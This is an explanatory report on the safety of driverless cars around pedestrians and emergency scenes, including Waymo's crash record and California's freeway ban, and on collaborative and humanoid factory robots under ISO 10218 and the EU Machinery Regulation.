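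Early braking is a strong signal because it gives a pedestrian more time to see that a car is slowing. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, starts to slow 48 metres before it stops and takes seven seconds to do so. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it starts to slow only 19 metres before the same stopping point and stops in less than three seconds.

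External displays and gentle braking also work together, since a display announcing a stop is less convincing when the car is still approaching fast. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tested a real automated car at a crosswalk, with a backup driver hidden behind the sun visor. People felt safer when the display accompanied gentle braking, and their crossing decisions suggested that the display was effective in that combination.

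A driverless car should rely first on early braking to show pedestrians that it is yielding, because everyone can see it and nobody has to learn a code. A display is most useful once the car has stopped, when its motion no longer shows whether it is waiting for the pedestrian, letting out a passenger or about to move off. Even then, "I am waiting" is a better message than "Walk", because a pedestrian who obeys "Walk" may step in front of another car in the next lane.

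The largest recent source of field evidence is the crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis. Over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. This suggests that pedestrians and driverless cars can usually get past each other safely. The record cannot settle the argument about displays, because Waymo's cars have both a roof display and their own style of braking.

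Crash counts also leave out people who jumped out of the way in time. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents of various kinds. San Francisco residents described close calls involving cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs.

### At emergency scenes

Pedestrians mostly need a car to give way, but police officers, firefighters and road workers need it to do what they want, which may contradict the road markings or traffic lights. A human driver who sees smoke, a fire engine at an odd angle and an officer with a raised hand can usually work out that the street is closed, even without having seen that exact arrangement before.

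In July 2026, the US road safety regulator told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that these were "edge cases", the industry's term for rare situations that are hard for software to handle, and called the failures a "functional insufficiency". It summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety problems.

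The letter includes no company names or incident counts, so it does not show how often driverless cars handle emergency scenes badly, or whether human drivers do better. But the agency is right that such scenes are an ordinary part of city traffic, and a taxi fleet that drives millions of miles a week will encounter them constantly.

According to Maxwell, city leaders in Austin said that Waymo's cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Responders expect traffic to clear a path. An officer can shout or point at a human driver who is in the way, but shouting at an empty car may achieve nothing. Someone then has to reach the company or move the car by hand, as emergency workers did with two cars after the San Francisco blackout. Maxwell also reports that San Francisco police are often called out to stalled robotaxis.

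Texas and California both introduced new rules in 2026, and the two states give responders different powers.

| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | Companies need a state authorisation and must file a plan for dealing with first responders | Companies need a state permit, with stricter safety criteria than before |
| During an incident | Police can check a car's authorisation online and phone the state for help with vehicle data | Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds; officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes |
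| Afterwards | Police and the public can complain to the state | Police can cite the company for traffic violations; the state can restrict or suspend its permit |

The Texas rules apply only to commercial vehicles. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced on 2 June that the state had begun enforcing them. Under the law, the "operator" is whoever causes the driving system to engage, which usually makes the company responsible. However, TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) tells police that the department can act against a company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that holds up an ambulance might meet that standard, because the delay could kill a patient, but one that keeps driving slowly around a closed street might not.

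Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state's public list, had 18 plans for first responders in February. A paramedic who finds a driverless lorry across the road has no time to look up which plan applies. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed a general guide for responders and another to help them recognise automated vehicles, but its research found gaps in knowledge and policy. A standard way to stop and move any driverless vehicle would be easier to remember than 18 plans.

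California's rules give responders more options at the scene. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes the two-minute deadline and the new power to cite companies. According to Automotive Fleet, cars already inside a no-entry zone must leave, and no others may enter until the incident is over. This rule suits a large fire, which lasts for hours, but does little about a car that is already close, because a car at 100 km/h travels more than three kilometres in two minutes.

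### Waymo on California's freeways

In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up", he told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Police followed the car. Waymo suspended freeway trips that month and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones.

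Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in late July and early August with new software, which the company said included "advanced scene recognition" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, using patrol cars to slow and hold back traffic while somebody cleared debris. The officers expected everyone to stay behind them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car eventually settled back into the stopped traffic. Barmann describes the same video in harsher terms, saying the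 car "tried blasting past" the police.

People on the road had different options in the two November incidents. Road workers had relied on the closure to keep traffic out, and once a car was inside, they could do little except get out of its way. The officers on Interstate 280 could at least block the car with their own vehicles, a manoeuvre they improvised without any contact with Waymo. It worked because the car responded to a physical obstacle, but swerving in front of a moving car to keep it back is risky.

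It is not clear why the car tried to pass. Barmann wonders whether it recognises police only when their lights are flashing. The software may instead have identified the patrol cars as police but treated them as slow traffic to overtake. In that case, better detection would not fix the problem, because the software would still need to recognise a traffic break.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they kept entering active construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV also said the restrictions and corrections after the May incidents had not been enough, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway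 Operations* (2026).

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept running normally on city streets. The California ban has no end date. A second article by Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

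The lack of collisions is a weak argument against the ban, because roads are closed to protect people working where cars normally drive, and a regulator does not have to wait until a car hits one of them. The stronger argument for the ban is that Waymo had already recalled its cars over this problem, updated the software and returned to the freeways, and then three cars made the same kind of mistake on one day.

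### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's safety record on city streets is nevertheless very good. By its own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The table gives totals for 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
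|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The last row helps show whether other drivers can predict what Waymo's cars will do. A car that brakes for no obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind. In ordinary traffic, each rear-end crash involves one car running into another. If Waymo's cars never ran into anybody, and other drivers ran into them as often as into any other car, the number of these crashes would fall by about half, which is close to the actual drop. So the figures give no sign that surprising stops cause many extra injuries. This is only a rough check, because the figures do not show which vehicle was in front.

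An independent analysis supports the main result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

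Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. That is the right standard for judging whether driverless taxis make today's streets safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also had to correct the human figures for unreported injury crashes, which it estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's.

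### What a crash rate leaves out

The 82% figure is consistent with California's decision because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves to avoid one and hits a lamp post. It also leaves out ambulance delays, including those in which the patient dies.

A low crash rate can also depend on other people's skill. The number of crashes caused by a car's surprising behaviour is roughly the number of surprises multiplied by the share in which other people fail to avoid a crash. Suppose one car surprises somebody every 1,000 miles, and people avoid a crash 999 times out of 1,000. A second car surprises somebody every 100,000 miles, but people avoid a crash only nine times out of ten. Both cause one crash per million miles, yet people near the first car have to brake,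 swerve or jump back 100 times as often. The officers on Interstate 280 avoided a crash, so the crash statistics did not record the incident.

Predictable driving can still be dangerous, as when a driver races through the same junction every morning. An unexpected action may also be harmless, such as a car stopping to let someone cross. Counting surprises therefore doesn't measure how serious they were. Viral videos are even weaker evidence, because they don't show how many similar encounters went well or how often human drivers make the same mistake.

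Waymo told CNN that the reported incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a sensible measure of risk for a passenger, but a firefighter needs to know what happens when a driverless car reaches a fire. Suppose that a car comes across an emergency scene every 20,000 miles and mishandles one in 20. It would fail only once in 400,000 miles, but that adds up to nearly 700 failures over 271 million miles, and responders would have trouble with 5% of the driverless cars they met.

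These numbers are invented because companies do not publish the real ones. A useful report would include how many emergency scenes, work zones and police signals a fleet encountered, and how often somebody had to intervene or get out of the way. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill did not advance.

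## What makes a workplace shared with robots safe and workable?

Factories have traditionally protected workers from robot arms by putting the arms in cages. Workers then have little need to predict an arm's movements, but they also cannot work on the same part as the robot. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are smaller, lighter and slower than traditional arms and can work beside people without a cage.

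*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four ways to operate a robot that shares a workspace with people under a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The robot can stop whenever somebody enters its workspace, or a person can guide it by hand. The other two methods let it keep working by itself near people. One slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, and the other limits the force of any contact.

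### Keeping a distance

The first method is called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track where people are, and the robot slows down early enough to stop before anyone can reach it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives ISO's formula for the distance the robot must keep:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example in the table uses values from *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022). A person may approach at up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and react, then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it is moving at 1 metre per second, braking takes another 0.2 seconds.

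| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S_h* | The person's movement until the robot stops | 2 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.60 m |
| *S_r* | The robot's movement before it reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| *S_s* | The robot's movement while braking | (1 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) | 0.10 m |
| *Z_d* | Error in locating the person | From the sensors | 0.004 m |
| *S_p* | Distance the robot must keep | Sum | 0.80 m |

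The two remaining terms are *C*, how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them, and *Z_r*, the error in the robot's position. The experiment's formula does not include them separately, so the example sets both to zero.

Three quarters of the distance the robot must keep comes from the person's movement, so slower sensors require a larger gap. If the robot took 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, it would have to keep 2 metres away.

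A robot can also use the formula in reverse to work out how fast it may move at a measured distance *S*. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the result, written here with *E* for the fixed allowances (*C*, *Z_d* and *Z_r*):

maximum speed = √(v² + (aT)² − 2a(E − S)) − aT − v

Here *v* is the person's speed, *a* the robot's braking rate and *T* the robot's reaction time. With the same values as before, the robot may move at 1.88 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres away and at 0.53 metres per second when the person is 0.5 metres away. It must stop when the person is within about 20 centimetres.

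The method assumes that the person is always about to rush at the robot, so someone standing still beside the arm slows it as much as someone lunging towards it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, say that such assumptions cause unnecessary halts, and propose using the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will come. Most factories use a cruder method than the continuous formula. According to Tusseyeva and colleagues, their robots change speed only when a person crosses a set distance, which loses more time.

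### Limiting the force

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it from causing serious injury. The formula in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* treats the body as a spring that the robot compresses:

maximum speed = (F / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

*F* is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, *k* is the part's stiffness, and *m_r* and *m_h* are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

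For example, if the force limit were 150 newtons, the stiffness 50 newtons per millimetre and the robot's effective mass 10 kilograms (all invented numbers), the robot could hit a 1-kilogram hand at up to 0.70 metres per second, because the hand would give way. With the same limit and stiffness, it could hit a 40-kilogram torso at only 0.24 metres per second. A hand trapped against a table cannot give way, so the speed limit would be 0.21 metres per second, and the robot would also have to stop pushing.

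Limiting the force of a robot's arm requires no sensors to track people, but the robot always has to move slowly if it might touch anyone. The limit also does little good if the arm is holding a knife. Force limits can be combined with tracking people so that the robot can avoid them. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers around a person's hand and has a light design to limit injury if that fails.

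### Fast robots and unpredictable ones

A robot can comply with either rule and still be unpleasant to work beside. In *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013) put 28 people in a virtual factory, where a large robot arm held up parts for them to inspect while they also did a separate production task. Everyone worked with the robot at two speeds, 75 and 140 centimetres per second. The robot repeated the same path for one group and often changed direction for the other.

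Average workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose from 40.7 at the lower speed to 44.7 at the higher speed. Speed accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings that remained after the researchers removed stable differences between people. Inspections took an average of 4.3 seconds with the predictable robot and 4.9 seconds with the unpredictable one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Performance on the production task did not differ.

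The robot's speed mainly affected how hard the work felt, while predictability seemed to affect how quickly people did it. The group's 2017 article, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, reports the same pattern and adds that faster movements made people more anxious. That study used a very similar virtual workplace, so it is not an independent check.

*How should workplaces involving collaborative robots be designed?* (2013) summarizes this experiment and a companion one. The summary, by IFA, the German institute where the researchers worked, reports that people performed worse when the robot moved too slowly and felt more anxious when it was close.

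### Robots that go around people

A robot can avoid a person by changing its path instead of slowing down. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that planned its movements around the person with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster, and the person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more. The robot spent 17.3% less time idle, and the distance between the two was 15.1% greater. People also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot.

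Tusseyeva and colleagues got a less favourable result for the adaptive robot. They had 48 students and university employees sort small parts while a real cobot moved cubes across the same table. In some sessions the cobot kept to a fixed path and slowed down when the person was near. In others it continually replanned its path to avoid them. Replanning cut the average time per cube from 20.0 to 11.8 seconds. But when people ranked four versions of the robot from safest (1) to least safe (4), the fixed path averaged 2.15 and replanning 2.77. Questionnaires after each session and heart rates showed no significant difference between the two.

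The two studies may have reached different results because they used different baselines. Lasota and Shah compared their adaptive robot with one that took the shortest path, while Tusseyeva and colleagues compared theirs with a fixed-path cobot that already slowed down near people. The two adaptive robots may also have used the extra distance differently. Tusseyeva and colleagues' cobot moved away from the person partly so that it could speed up, which made it faster and less predictable to work beside.

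The other two versions of the cobot also slowed down when the person's heart rate rose, which made the robot less productive without making people feel safer. With the fixed path, people felt slightly less safe (4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.31), possibly because the robot stopped more often. People felt safer after their first four-minute session, whichever version they started with, so short experiments may exaggerate how uneasy experienced workers would feel.

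### An experiment in which workload did not change

Lopez and colleagues tested 111 people with a real robot arm. The arm either sped up or slowed down as it avoided the person, at either a short or a long distance, and each participant experienced all four combinations. Average workload was low in every condition, from 2.38 to 2.56, and neither speed (p = 0.353) nor distance (p = 0.491) significantly affected it.

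Average workload scores differed by only 0.06 points between the two speed profiles and 0.12 between the two distances, while individual scores typically varied by about 1.1 points. Given the size of the experiment, a large effect of either factor on workload in this task is unlikely.

This conflicts with the German results less than it may seem to. Koppenborg and colleagues nearly doubled the robot's speed throughout a demanding double task, while Lopez and colleagues changed only how the robot moved out of the way. The German institute's finding about distance was about anxiety, which people can feel without finding the work harder.

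Speed changed what people thought of the robot. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, they rated the arm that slowed down about 0.3 points closer to "hesitant". They also rated it as weaker, rougher and more fragile. These differences are modest, and a robot that looks confident is not necessarily safer, because people might stand too close to it.

In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a robot that slowed down gradually to one that came in faster and braked abruptly. Slowing down is reassuring when a large industrial robot approaches a worker, as in that study, but an arm that slows down while dodging someone's hand may just look unsure of where to go.

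### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool on the arm and the surrounding space. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 versions in 2025. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the main changes to Part 1, including two classes of robot with different requirements for safety functions, a test of the maximum force that robots in the first class can exert, and rules on cybersecurity.

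The new edition also incorporates the earlier specification on collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formulas for separation distance are now in a normative annex, which is a binding part of the standard. The method for measuring contact forces is in an informative annex, which only gives guidance. An installer can follow this guidance and let the robot hit a measuring device with springs and padding to check that a real collision stays within the limits.

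Part 2 has important gaps for newer robots. According to ISO (2025), it does not cover hazards caused by a robot's mobility when it is mounted on a moving platform, and it excludes consumer robots and places the public can access. Distance and force limits are also meant to prevent injury and do not ensure that a worker can tell what the robot will do next.

### The European Machinery Regulation

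The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. A 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms the date. Sellers can still sell individual machines that were already on the market under the old rules.

Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to minimise operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, including by not letting the machine set the pace of work and by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The monitoring requirement agrees with the research on vigilance, and a job spent watching a robot for rare faults would be hard to reconcile with it.

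Section 1.1.6(g) requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement. Each machine must also make its "planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" clear to operators. Legible motion could show that a robot is reaching for a cup, but not why. Manufacturers will probably need displays or speech to explain the reason.

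The requirement applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, so an arm that repeats a fixed program is probably outside it. It also covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Someone who fits parts at the next bench may not be an operator, although that person may most need to know how the machine will move.

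Another section partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to protect people from dangerous contact and from the psychological stress of working with a machine, in ways suited to workplaces where people and machines share a space without collaborating. It does not require the machine to signal its planned actions to those people.

The regulation also requires control systems to keep learning machines within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, which would help investigators find out why a robot moved unexpectedly.

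The EU has not yet written some of its rules for machines that use AI. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements. The rest of the regulation still applies from January 2027.

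### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots raise problems that a fixed arm does not. Suppose one packs car parts on a production line and succeeds 95% of the time. That rate would suggest that the robot can do useful work, but it doesn't measure how safe the robot is to stand beside. One attempt in 20 would fail, and a worker who had to deal with each failure would often be within the robot's reach.

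Balance is the biggest difference between a two-legged robot and an arm bolted to the floor. The arm stays where it is when it stops, but a two-legged robot has to keep making small movements to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on someone. The separation formula assumes that the danger ends when the robot stops. However, a humanoid 1.7 metres tall could topple onto a person 0.80 metres away, the distance the robot kept in the earlier example.

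The Machinery Regulation's requirements are awkward for humanoid robots that need power to balance. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating new risks. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. A humanoid could kneel or sit down first, but that takes time and requires clear floor. The regulation does allow an operational stop that leaves the power on, provided that the machine monitors the stop condition. A loss of power must not create a hazard either, but a humanoid with a flat battery cannot balance.

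The area a humanoid can reach also moves as it walks, so workers can't learn to stay behind a line painted on the floor, as they can with a fixed arm. The robot can bend, turn or swing a box at head height. Sensors mounted at one workstation will not protect people in the next aisle, so the robot has to detect them itself or get the information from sensors throughout the building.

A humanoid robot's appearance may also mislead people. Workers may assume that it sees whatever its face is pointing at, but its cameras may cover more or less than that. They may also expect it to step aside when they say "excuse me", or to notice that they are carrying something heavy. A humanoid could use its head and hands to show what it is about to do, but a turn of the head will help only if it corresponds to what the robot has detected. There is little direct evidence on any of this from factories.

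ISO has been working since 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. In the meantime, manufacturers can apply parts of ISO 10218 to a humanoid's arms, but they must work out for themselves how far away people should stand in case the robot falls.
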